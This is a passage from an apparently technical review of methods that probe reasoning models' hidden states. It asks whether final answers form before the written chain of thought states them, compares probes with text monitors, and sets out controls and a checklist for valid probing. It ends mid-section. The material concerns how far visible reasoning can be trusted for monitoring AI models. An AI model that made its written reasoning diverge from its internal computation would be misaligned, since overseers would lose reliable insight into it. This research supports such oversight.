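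An attention probe's extra power could let it combine clues from different parts of the text that the model has not yet combined. To check that their probe wasn't learning the task, Boppana and colleagues trained another on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. This result doesn't rule out that the probe learned the task, because random labels contain no rule that carries over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance on them.

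Forced answers are a better check because the model itself does the combining. They also need no training data and work for open-ended questions. But a forced answer shows what the model would say if interrupted, and the interruption can change the answer. In two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, when the answer should be easier to predict. When forced answers and the probe disagreed early in the full DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on exam questions, the forced answers were right more often. So neither method gives a reliable upper limit on what the hidden states contain.

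### Easy and hard questions

The exam questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. For comparison, Boppana and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the first step of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In some layers of DeepSeek-R1, the probe was more accurate than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved together. The probe's accuracy there, averaged over the chain, was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

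Although the result was much lower, there was still some signal at the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond. At least one of the probe and the forced answer was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast between the benchmarks by fitting smooth curves to the accuracies and measuring how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. If position runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.417 means that the monitor gained roughly 42 percentage points on the probe over the chain. For GPT-OSS the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. The measure ignores constant gaps, so it would be zero for a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout.

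The probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, so some of the lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond could come from the change of dataset. Further training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, though that is very little data. Forced answers, which involve no training, showed the same contrast, which is stronger evidence that the change of dataset is not the only cause.

Smaller models seem to need more of their reasoning to answer the same questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55.4% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73.4% for one with 32 billion, and 88.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1. In the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The distilled models started out as Qwen models, so size isn't the only difference.

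### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Actually" and appear to change course. If the probe's confidence stayed high while they did this, the doubt would look like an imitation of thinking. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark every step where a model backtracked, had a new realisation or reconsidered something. They then separated out the reasoning chains in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, this was 215 of 522 chains.

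These confident chains contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction is too strong for a difference of about two to one. A fair number of these apparent changes of mind happened while the probe's prediction barely moved.

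Matching individual turning points to shifts in the probe worked less well. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift of at least 20 points as in other stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed with the window size and the threshold. Turning points therefore indicate something about a whole response, but they don't reliably mark when the predicted answer changes.

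### Stopping early

If the answer is decodable early, a developer could stop the reasoning there and save the cost of the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain once the probe's confidence reached a threshold, and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a web summary from the company where most of them work, gives these results, with a threshold of 95% for DeepSeek-R1:

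| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full chain's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The apparent gain on GPQA-Diamond is about one question. The savings depend on the threshold. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek-R1 used 50% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, presumably also from a looser threshold.

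These results depend on the probe's confidence being well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 probe was well calibrated on both datasets, but the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

### What a gap between probe and monitor means

When the probe predicts the final answer better than the monitor does, the hidden states contain information about the answer that the text has not yet stated. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Goodfire adds that the term doesn't imply deception, and that if only accuracy matters, a model may be right to keep reasoning when it is already confident.

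Some of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions. The probe always outputs an option, while the monitor had to answer "N/A" rather than guess and could not use its own knowledge of the subject. A text classifier trained on the same final answers would be a fairer comparison, because it could learn the same patterns in the questions as the probe. If it matched the probe, the gap would reflect the monitor's restrictions rather than information missing from the text.

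The later steps can still be true when there is a gap. In the pen example, a probe might decode "£9" at the first word, but three packs at £3 would still come to £9.

The later steps may also change the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe initially predicted option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to option C. Up to that point the reasoning would have looked performative, and a rule that stopped the model when the probe reached 90% confidence would probably have returned the wrong answer.

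Boppana and colleagues contrast this with a question about the phrase "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start and never changed, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. They present this as an example of performative reasoning, and it may well be one, but a genuine check that found no mistake would also leave the probe's confidence unchanged. We can't tell from a single chain whether a check happened to confirm the answer or could never have changed it.

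### Answers that appear only at the end

In other studies, probes can decode almost nothing until late in the chain. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, can reason before deciding or decide immediately. They trained a separate linear probe at each position, chose the layer without using the test data, and compared the results with those of a classifier given only the words of the conversation.

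| Where the probe reads | AUC for the decision |
|---|---|
| Conversation text only, no hidden states | 0.631 |
| End of the prompt | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning | 0.64–0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the hidden states predicted the decision barely better than the conversation did. Mendi and Bent had also fine-tuned a second version of the model to decide without reasoning, and in that version a probe at the end of the prompt reached 0.997. A linear probe at that position can evidently detect a decision that the model has already made.

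The experiment used 196 examples and only four positions within the reasoning, so the jump could have come anywhere in the last quarter. Mendi and Bent also warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may simply recover what the model has just written. These figures come from short reconstructed conversations. In whole conversations, Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal that went beyond the text before the reasoning began.

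The flat stretch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the linear probes each read a single token. In DeepSeek-R1, probes of that kind missed answers that attention-pooling probes found easily. These figures don't show whether an attention-pooling probe would have found the decision earlier.

Mendi and Bent's behavioural tests suggest that the earlier reasoning did contribute to the model's decisions. Cutting the reasoning halfway changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without its reasoning, the base model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and any disruption pushed it towards speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning had a modest but statistically reliable effect, pulling decisions back towards those made with the full chain. A forced answer can also mislead, because much of the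 change came from interrupting the model rather than from removing what it had written.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used 12 kinds of task to test Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they trained on those tasks. Their probe passes a single hidden state through a small non-linear network, then scores the possible answers with the model's own output matrix. In one task, Parity, the models had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They worked through the digits in order, and any remaining digit could still change the answer.

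Just before the model counted the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.51, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Just after, it gave 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. In another task, which asks whether two points in a network are connected, the probe likewise could detect the answer only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues conclude that on such tasks the precise answer emerges only in the last one or two steps.

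The study found earlier signals on commonsense questions and on MMLU, which agrees with *Reasoning Theater*. But the early probe was usually less accurate than the same model answering directly without written reasoning, so the study describes the signal as a rough gist rather than a worked-out answer. The probe's lower accuracy could also be partly due to reading one token at a time.

The probe's early predictions were still useful in practice. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

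The timing thus seems to depend on the task. Probes tend to decode answers early when the model can largely recall them, and late when the answers require a series of dependent steps, as in Kudo and colleagues' chained sums. However, Han and colleagues argue that some probes detect the candidate answer the model is about to mention rather than its final answer.

### The commitment boundary

The averages in *Reasoning Theater* leave open whether individual chains settle gradually or suddenly. Scalena and colleagues examined this with forced answers after every sentence, using GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on maths, logic and science questions. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

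$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so this formula would find a boundary even if confidence grew evenly. The size of that rise is evidence that the boundary is real. In 3,119 maths chains from GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the largest rise, some chains passed through confident guesses that the model later dropped. Those chains were more than twice as long as chains that went straight to the final answer.

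Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while GPT-OSS 20B reached it after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues say that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. They may differ partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removes many easy questions and most cases where the answer was fixed in advance.

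They describe the steps after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that these steps leave the final answer unchanged. To test this, they altered numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B on competition maths problems. These are the shares of chains that kept their original answer:

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

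The steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but the comparison is biased towards that conclusion. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later steps, they left the earlier reasoning intact for the model to draw on, whereas when they altered the earlier steps, they deleted everything afterwards. Altering half of the numbers in the later steps still changed 28% of answers, so those steps could also affect the answer.

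The unaltered later steps might also serve another purpose, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions. Scalena and colleagues note that their method measures only the effect on the forced answer, so it can't rule out these roles. Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so the wording alone doesn't show which side a sentence is on.

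Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so they also trained attention probes to classify each sentence as containing no guess, a temporary guess or the final one. The probes include attention pooling and a non-linear layer, although the abstract describes these stages as linearly decodable. On maths problems, the probe detected the boundary exactly or up to two sentences late in 92% of chains from GPT-OSS 20B. Stopping at the first "final" prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Both did better than cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length.

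### Probes for correctness ask something else

Some of the best-known curves of this kind come from probes that predict whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split long chains of reasoning wherever the model proposed an answer and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each proposal with the true answer. They then trained a small network to predict the result from the hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases, the best network they found was purely linear.

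For a distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probes' AUCs were 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of maths problems, 0.80 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Probes trained on one of the first two sets worked well on the other but did worse on the logic puzzles. Stopping the reasoning when the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

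Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether a proposed answer would be right before the model had finished working it out. The probe was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through that stretch of reasoning, compared with 79% at its best. A correctness probe need not contain any information about which answer the model will give, so its output can't be compared with the answer in the text, and its early accuracy doesn't show that the answer forms early.

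*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.787 for predicting success from the first step alone. The paper interprets this as the model knowing from the start whether its reasoning will succeed, but the difficulty of the question could also explain it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared hidden states with the visible text 48 tokens into the reasoning. On responses that had not yet stated an answer, hidden states gave an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. Across questions, however, hidden states did not beat every classifier based on the visible words.

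## Ruling out signals that only look like a settled answer

Just before a model writes "£12", its hidden state must contain what the remaining layers need to produce "£12", whether £12 is its final answer or an option it is about to reject. An answer probe at that position may therefore be detecting the next word rather than a settled answer. If the next word is also the final answer, the probe's score looks the same in either case.

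Han and colleagues measured how much this can affect a probe. They used the puzzles described earlier, in which every candidate answer appears once and in the same role, and aligned Qwen3.5-4B's chains at the token where the conclusion first names the answer. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe's accuracy at identifying the final answer was 0.182, about the same as guessing. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after the name.

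That drop is hard to explain if every hidden state carries a settled answer. A model could store its answer at particular tokens and retrieve it through attention, so the curve alone doesn't rule out a settled answer. But it does show that an answer probe can score very well simply because of where the researcher applied it.

### Two probes at the same token

Han and colleagues therefore tested probes on cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions. In each chain, they found the first wrong candidate the model named before naming the right one, and took the hidden state at the token just before that name. They kept only correct responses, so the candidate about to be named was always wrong and the final answer was always right. They then trained two probes of the same design on these hidden states, one to predict the candidate about to be named and the other to predict the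 final answer.

Each probe scores candidate $k$ by comparing the hidden state with a vector for that candidate:

$$s_k = (Ux)\cdot(Va_k)$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled hidden state, $a_k$ is the vector that the same model produces for the candidate's name, and the trained matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce each to four numbers. Each vector has 2,560 entries, so the two matrices have 20,480 weights in total. For any one candidate, the score is still a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so the probe is about as limited as an ordinary linear one.

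The two probes need different baselines, or nulls, meaning the accuracy that a probe could reach without the information in question. A guess at the final answer among $K$ candidates is right $1/K$ of the time. The imminent mention is never the right candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right candidate would be choosing among $K-1$ names. Han and colleagues therefore used the stricter null of $1/(K-1)$ for the imminent mention. They defined the emission gap as the difference between the two probes' margins over their nulls:

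$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big] - \Big[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K}\big]\Big]$$

where $M$ is the imminent mention, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over puzzles with different numbers of candidates. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the imminent mention scored 0.966 against a null of 0.234, while the probe for the final answer scored 0.221 against 0.186:

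$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 = 0.697$$

The published gap is 0.696. Rounding each input to three decimals can explain a difference of one thousandth. Larger differences are possible because Han and colleagues trained each probe three times and reported medians, and the median gap need not equal the gap between two medians. On a broader set of positions, the gap calculated from the published accuracies is 0.495, but the published gap is 0.511.

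Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.575. Qwen3.5-4B also showed it on a public set of logical deduction problems, with a gap of 0.511, but that evidence is weaker. Only 61 chains had a suitable position, so Han and colleagues instead used a set that includes positions after the model had already named the answer.

These tests used hidden states from the last layer, which might have favoured the imminent mention because that layer is used to predict the next token. Han and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3.5-4B at four earlier layers. At layer 16 of 32, neither target was readable. From layer 20 onwards, accuracy was above 0.9 for the imminent mention but never exceeded 0.212 for the final answer.

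The small excess for the final answer, 0.035, may be real. It falls short of the threshold that Han and colleagues set in advance, but that test had only 353 positions. These came from only about a third of the correct responses, since the rest never named a wrong candidate first. On the broader set of 883 positions, an excess of 0.045 passed, but that set includes places where the answer was already in the text, so it can't settle whether the excess is real. The safe reading is that the imminent mention was far easier to decode than the final answer at these tokens, and some information about the final answer may also have been present.

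### Exam questions reverse the result

The same study contains a counterexample, and it deserves as much weight. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B exam questions from MMLU with its thinking mode switched on. They used an attention probe that pools all the text so far, like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, and labelled each chain with the model's own answer, including wrong ones. They trained on one set of questions and tested on 467 others. The table gives the lift, which is accuracy minus the baseline (here, always guessing the most common letter):

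| Layer | Imminent mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.230 | 0.628 |
| 31 | 0.173 | 0.576 |

Both targets were decodable, but the final answer was much more so, even though every test position had a different option coming up next.

Several checks, all added after the result was known, make it hard to dismiss the final-answer signal as copied text. At positions before the model had mentioned any option letter, the lift was 0.402. Predicting the most recently mentioned letter gave a lift of only 0.175. The probe also tracked the answer the model would give rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time.

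Han and colleagues set the rules for this test before generating its data, but only after two attempts on other models had failed their validity checks. The test gives good evidence about Qwen3-8B on MMLU, but it is less clear how far the result applies to other models and benchmarks.

It would be natural to conclude that models settle early on exam questions and late on puzzles. But the two experiments differ in almost everything:

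| | Puzzles | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Thinking mode | Off; the prompt asks for written reasoning | On |
| Responses kept | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
| Position | One token before a wrong candidate | Anywhere a different option comes up within 64 tokens |
| Probe input | One hidden state | All hidden states so far |
| Baseline | Random guessing | Most common letter |

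The choice of positions alone could matter a great deal. The hidden state one token before a name must contain that name, but sixty tokens before, the model may not yet have determined which option it will discuss next, so the imminent mention is harder to predict. The final answer, however, stays the same throughout a chain. Han and colleagues calculated that a predictor allowed to pick one letter per question, with hindsight, would score 0.577 on the imminent mention and would always be right about the final answer. The difference between the two lifts therefore does not measure how much information the model holds about each target.

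Han and colleagues tried to separate the causes by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with one protocol. The puzzle half of the experiment produced no usable statistics because the probes for the imminent mention did not train properly. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer at layer 19, by 0.356. The same model had strongly favoured the imminent mention on the puzzles, so a difference between models is probably not the whole explanation. But Han and colleagues wrote the rules for that run after its training checks had failed, and they class it as exploratory.

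Even when the model isn't about to mention its answer, the exam result doesn't show that it had decided early, because the answer may follow from the question.

### A failed steering check and a state swap

Han and colleagues also tried to find out which signal the model uses. They pushed hidden states at layer 20 in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They first checked this method at the point where the model writes its answer. Pushing towards another candidate there should change the answer, but it changed none of the 400 they tested.

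The push did affect the model, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. But a method that fails where it should work can't show that a signal is unused. Han and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the result and don't treat it as evidence against the successful steering by Cox and colleagues.

Their second intervention replaced a whole hidden state. Just before the model was about to name candidate B, they overwrote the layer-20 state with one from the same chain, taken just before a mention of a different candidate, C. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles:

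| Replacement state | Next mention is C | Next mention is B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| From before a mention of C | 0.700 | 0.277 |
| From a random position | 0.086 | 0.524 |
| From before another mention of B | 0.006 | 0.982 |
| Same state with added noise | 0.003 | 0.990 |

The hidden state clearly controls which name comes next, and the effect depends on the candidate rather than the size of the disturbance. Han and colleagues point out that this is nearly inevitable, because the state before a word must contain the information later layers need to produce that word.

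The final answer changed in only 0.5% of swapped cases and 0.3% of untouched ones. The swap altered one token at one layer, so this result does not prove that the final answer is stored elsewhere. The model still had access to the puzzle and all the earlier reasoning, and could have reached the same conclusion even after naming the wrong candidate. Han and colleagues had also not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

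### How much the probe learned by itself

A probe is a trained model, so part of its score may come from its own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Run" might get tag 17, and then it would have tag 17 in every sentence. Nothing in the model can represent these invented tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

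| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on real tags. The control task shows that the large non-linear probe could have reached its score mostly by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, so linear probes need the control too.

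Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe's accuracy without showing much about grammar. Choosing the most accurate layer for an answer probe carries the same risk, because the accuracy may come from word identity rather than a settled answer.

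A control task for written reasoning has to target whatever a probe could memorise, such as a hidden state's position in the chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied each hidden state from a chain of thought into a run of the same question without reasoning. They labelled the state by whether that run gave the correct answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks. States from early in a chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe that detected only position could beat chance. They built a control for this.

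The first control gave each position in the chain one random label, shared by all states at that position. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting a state's position. The second control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's true success rate but removed the link to individual questions. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.836 with real labels, 0.615 with random labels and 0.552 with shuffled labels, so position explains only a small part of the result. On a causal judgement task, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B reached an AUC of only 0.524, slightly below its random-label control.

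*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a good score on random labels must come entirely from the probe. It tests a different probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags. Taken at face value, that score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the other way. Low selectivity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the real information is missing.

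With plain label shuffling, a score away from chance means there is a leak in the data or the estimate of chance is wrong. A score at chance doesn't show that the probe is too simple to learn the task, and the same is true for the random labels in *Reasoning Theater*.

Han and colleagues ran into the second problem with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The imminent mention was one of three options, so they expected shuffled labels to give 0.333, but they got 0.426. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely than others to come next, and a probe can exploit this without using any information specific to the question. The gap of 0.422 in that experiment would have supported their main result, but they left it out of the evidence because the control had failed.

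Han and colleagues also trained four probes of different sizes on hidden states from before the reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million weights. As size increased, the probes memorised more of the training puzzles, and accuracy on those rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around the null of 0.176. So the original probe probably didn't miss an early answer in those states just because it was too small. The experiment didn't cover the tokens before a wrong candidate, where the probe for the final answer also scored low.

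### What the words already give away

The model computes its hidden states from the text, so a good enough reader could in principle recover everything in them from the text alone. A text-only baseline tests only whether simple cues in the wording are enough to match the probe.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, provide a clear example. Their Qwen3-8B agent managed files that were either locked or unlocked. A background process sometimes switched a lock and announced which file it had changed, but not the new setting. They trained linear probes to predict each file's current state from the last token of the prompt, and compared them with other methods on the same text:

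| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.791 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.490 |
| Classifier based on weighted word counts | 0.775 |
| Last lock setting written in the text | 0.760 |
| Program that replays every event | 1.000 |

The probe passes the shuffle test but gives no clear evidence of anything beyond the wording. Counting words does nearly as well, and the 1.6-point difference is within the margin of error. A reader who saw only the first two rows could conclude that the probe had tracked a changing state.

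A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning chain would end in a correct answer. The probe reached an AUC of 0.81 for both model sizes they tested. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. A simpler classifier using the same features did worse, so comparing the probe with that one would have exaggerated the probe's advantage. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the baseline by at least 0.05. The probe's lead was smaller than that, though statistically reliable.

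Probes sometimes keep their advantage over text classifiers. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes were better overall at identifying what kind of operation a stretch of reasoning performs. The exception was breaking a problem into parts, where counting words worked slightly better because models use standard phrases for this step.

Even if a probe beats a text baseline, it may only be detecting that the model is about to mention the answer. The hidden state has to contain the next word before it appears in the text, while the baseline classifier is restricted to the words so far.

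### Questions that appear on both sides of the split

Keeping the test questions out of the training data is not always enough, because different questions can share a person or a template. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures the effect on a set with several questions about each scientist. With a small neural network probing Llama, the AUC was 0.904 after a random split, but 0.765 when all questions about one person stayed on the same side of the split.

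The score for the same study's other method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping related problems together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 for any of five models. So a random split doesn't necessarily invalidate a result, but the only way to know is to run the stricter split, which takes little extra work.

Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset made of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe then gave the test example its partner's label, which was wrong, so accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. A researcher who used the leaky scores to choose a layer could easily have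 discarded a good one.

Mehrafarin and Konstas split their chains of thought into training and test sets by question. They used only the training questions to choose how strongly to penalise large weights in the probe.

### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe fails to find the final answer, the answer may not be in the model's activations, or the probe may be unable to detect it. Telling these apart requires a positive control, which is a case where the signal is definitely present and the probe should find it. Without one, a null result is only weak evidence that the answer is absent.

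Han and colleagues made their own positive control by planting a signal. They added the vector for the right candidate to every hidden state, at three strengths, and retrained the probe each time. On the puzzles, the accuracies for the final answer were:

| Planted strength | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| 0.03 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |

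The probe can evidently detect a candidate's vector planted at a tenth of full strength. The unaltered Qwen states scored below the weakest planted version, and the unaltered Llama states scored between the two weakest. Any natural signal of the same kind is therefore faint. But a model may represent its final answer in a different form, and this test doesn't measure how sensitive the probe is to other forms.

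In the same control on the logical deduction problems, the probe barely detected the signal planted at a tenth of full strength, which gave 0.177 against a null of 0.173. The probe's low score for the natural final answer on those problems is therefore little evidence either way.

They were stricter with a separate test of whether the prompt alone revealed the eventual answer on MMLU. In their first attempt, the probe could not reliably find the planted signal, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then changed how the probe represented the options and planted the signal again. This time the probe recovered a signal at a tenth of full strength with 0.882 accuracy. They looked at the natural states only after this check, and the probe scored 0.266 against a chance level of 0.250. This null result is meaningful for this probe at this position, provided that the model represents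 its answer in a form similar to the planted signal.

A test that rarely gives false positives can still miss real signals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) compares methods by implanting weak signals in data from image classifiers. One method raised no false alarms but missed a weak signal in all 20 trials of each setting. Another found the same signal in about half of the trials, with one false alarm in 40. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a study of networks during training, the test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data. Reporting that ratio is much more useful than reporting only that the test found nothing.

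A probe can give a null result because it failed to train. In the failed half of their matched comparison, Han and colleagues found that only 2 of 12 probes for Qwen3.5-4B's imminent mentions had reduced their error on the training data. The corresponding probes for Qwen3-8B ended with a loss between 1.80 and 1.91, while uniform guessing on the same kind of puzzle gave about 1.79. Han and colleagues did not calculate accuracies for these probes, because low accuracy would have looked like missing information when the probes had learned nothing.

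Software faults can also distort a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe on a Mistral model that scored an AUC of 0.534, indistinguishable from chance. The code had inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Correcting this changed the AUC and the choice of layer, but the paper doesn't interpret the corrected score because it lacks the necessary baselines.

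### A checklist for answer probes

The order matters, because a leak or an untrained probe makes every later number meaningless.

1. Split the data by question, and keep near-copies on the same side.
2. Check that the probe's error on the training data fell below the level of guessing.
3. Train on shuffled labels. If the score differs from the expected chance level, find out why before continuing.
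4. Train the best text-only classifier available on the same split, and decide beforehand how much the probe has to win by.
5. Run a control task with random labels tied to whatever the probe could memorise, such as the word or its position in the chain.
6. If the score is high, train a second probe for the imminent mention at the same tokens, and compare the two where the next candidate differs from the final answer.
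7. If the score is low, plant a signal, report the weakest one the probe can detect, and try a larger probe.

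## Comparing individual steps with what the model represents

An answer probe can show when an answer forms, but not whether the written steps describe how it formed. In the pen example, decoding "£9" halfway through the chain does not show whether the model ever divided twelve pens into three packs.

Some step-by-step measures concern only the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked at each step whether the hidden states favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it yet. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. This figure measures whether the answer appears in the text and the hidden states at the same time, so a chain could score perfectly even if every step before the answer described a calculation the model never did.

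The simplest step probes predict what a step contains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of each step. For school maths problems, the probe predicts the type of operation, such as addition or multiplication. The model has already written the step by then, so much of the probe's accuracy may come from the step's wording.

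In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model uses the strategy that its steps describe. They measure this with CoT-Interpretability Alignment.

### Two labels and one score

The measure starts from one strategy chosen in advance, such as relying on a hint. Each response gets two yes/no labels: whether the text shows the strategy, and whether an interpretability tool, usually a linear probe, finds it inside the model. Let $a$ be the share of responses where both labels are yes, $b$ the share where only the probe's is, $c$ the share where only the text's is, and $d$ the share where neither is. The score is the macro F1, the average of one F1 value for "yes" and one for "no":

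$$F_1^{+} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad F_1^{-} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{F_1^{+} + F_1^{-}}{2}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on the hint task, the four shares are 10.8%, 27.0%, 4.6% and 57.6%:

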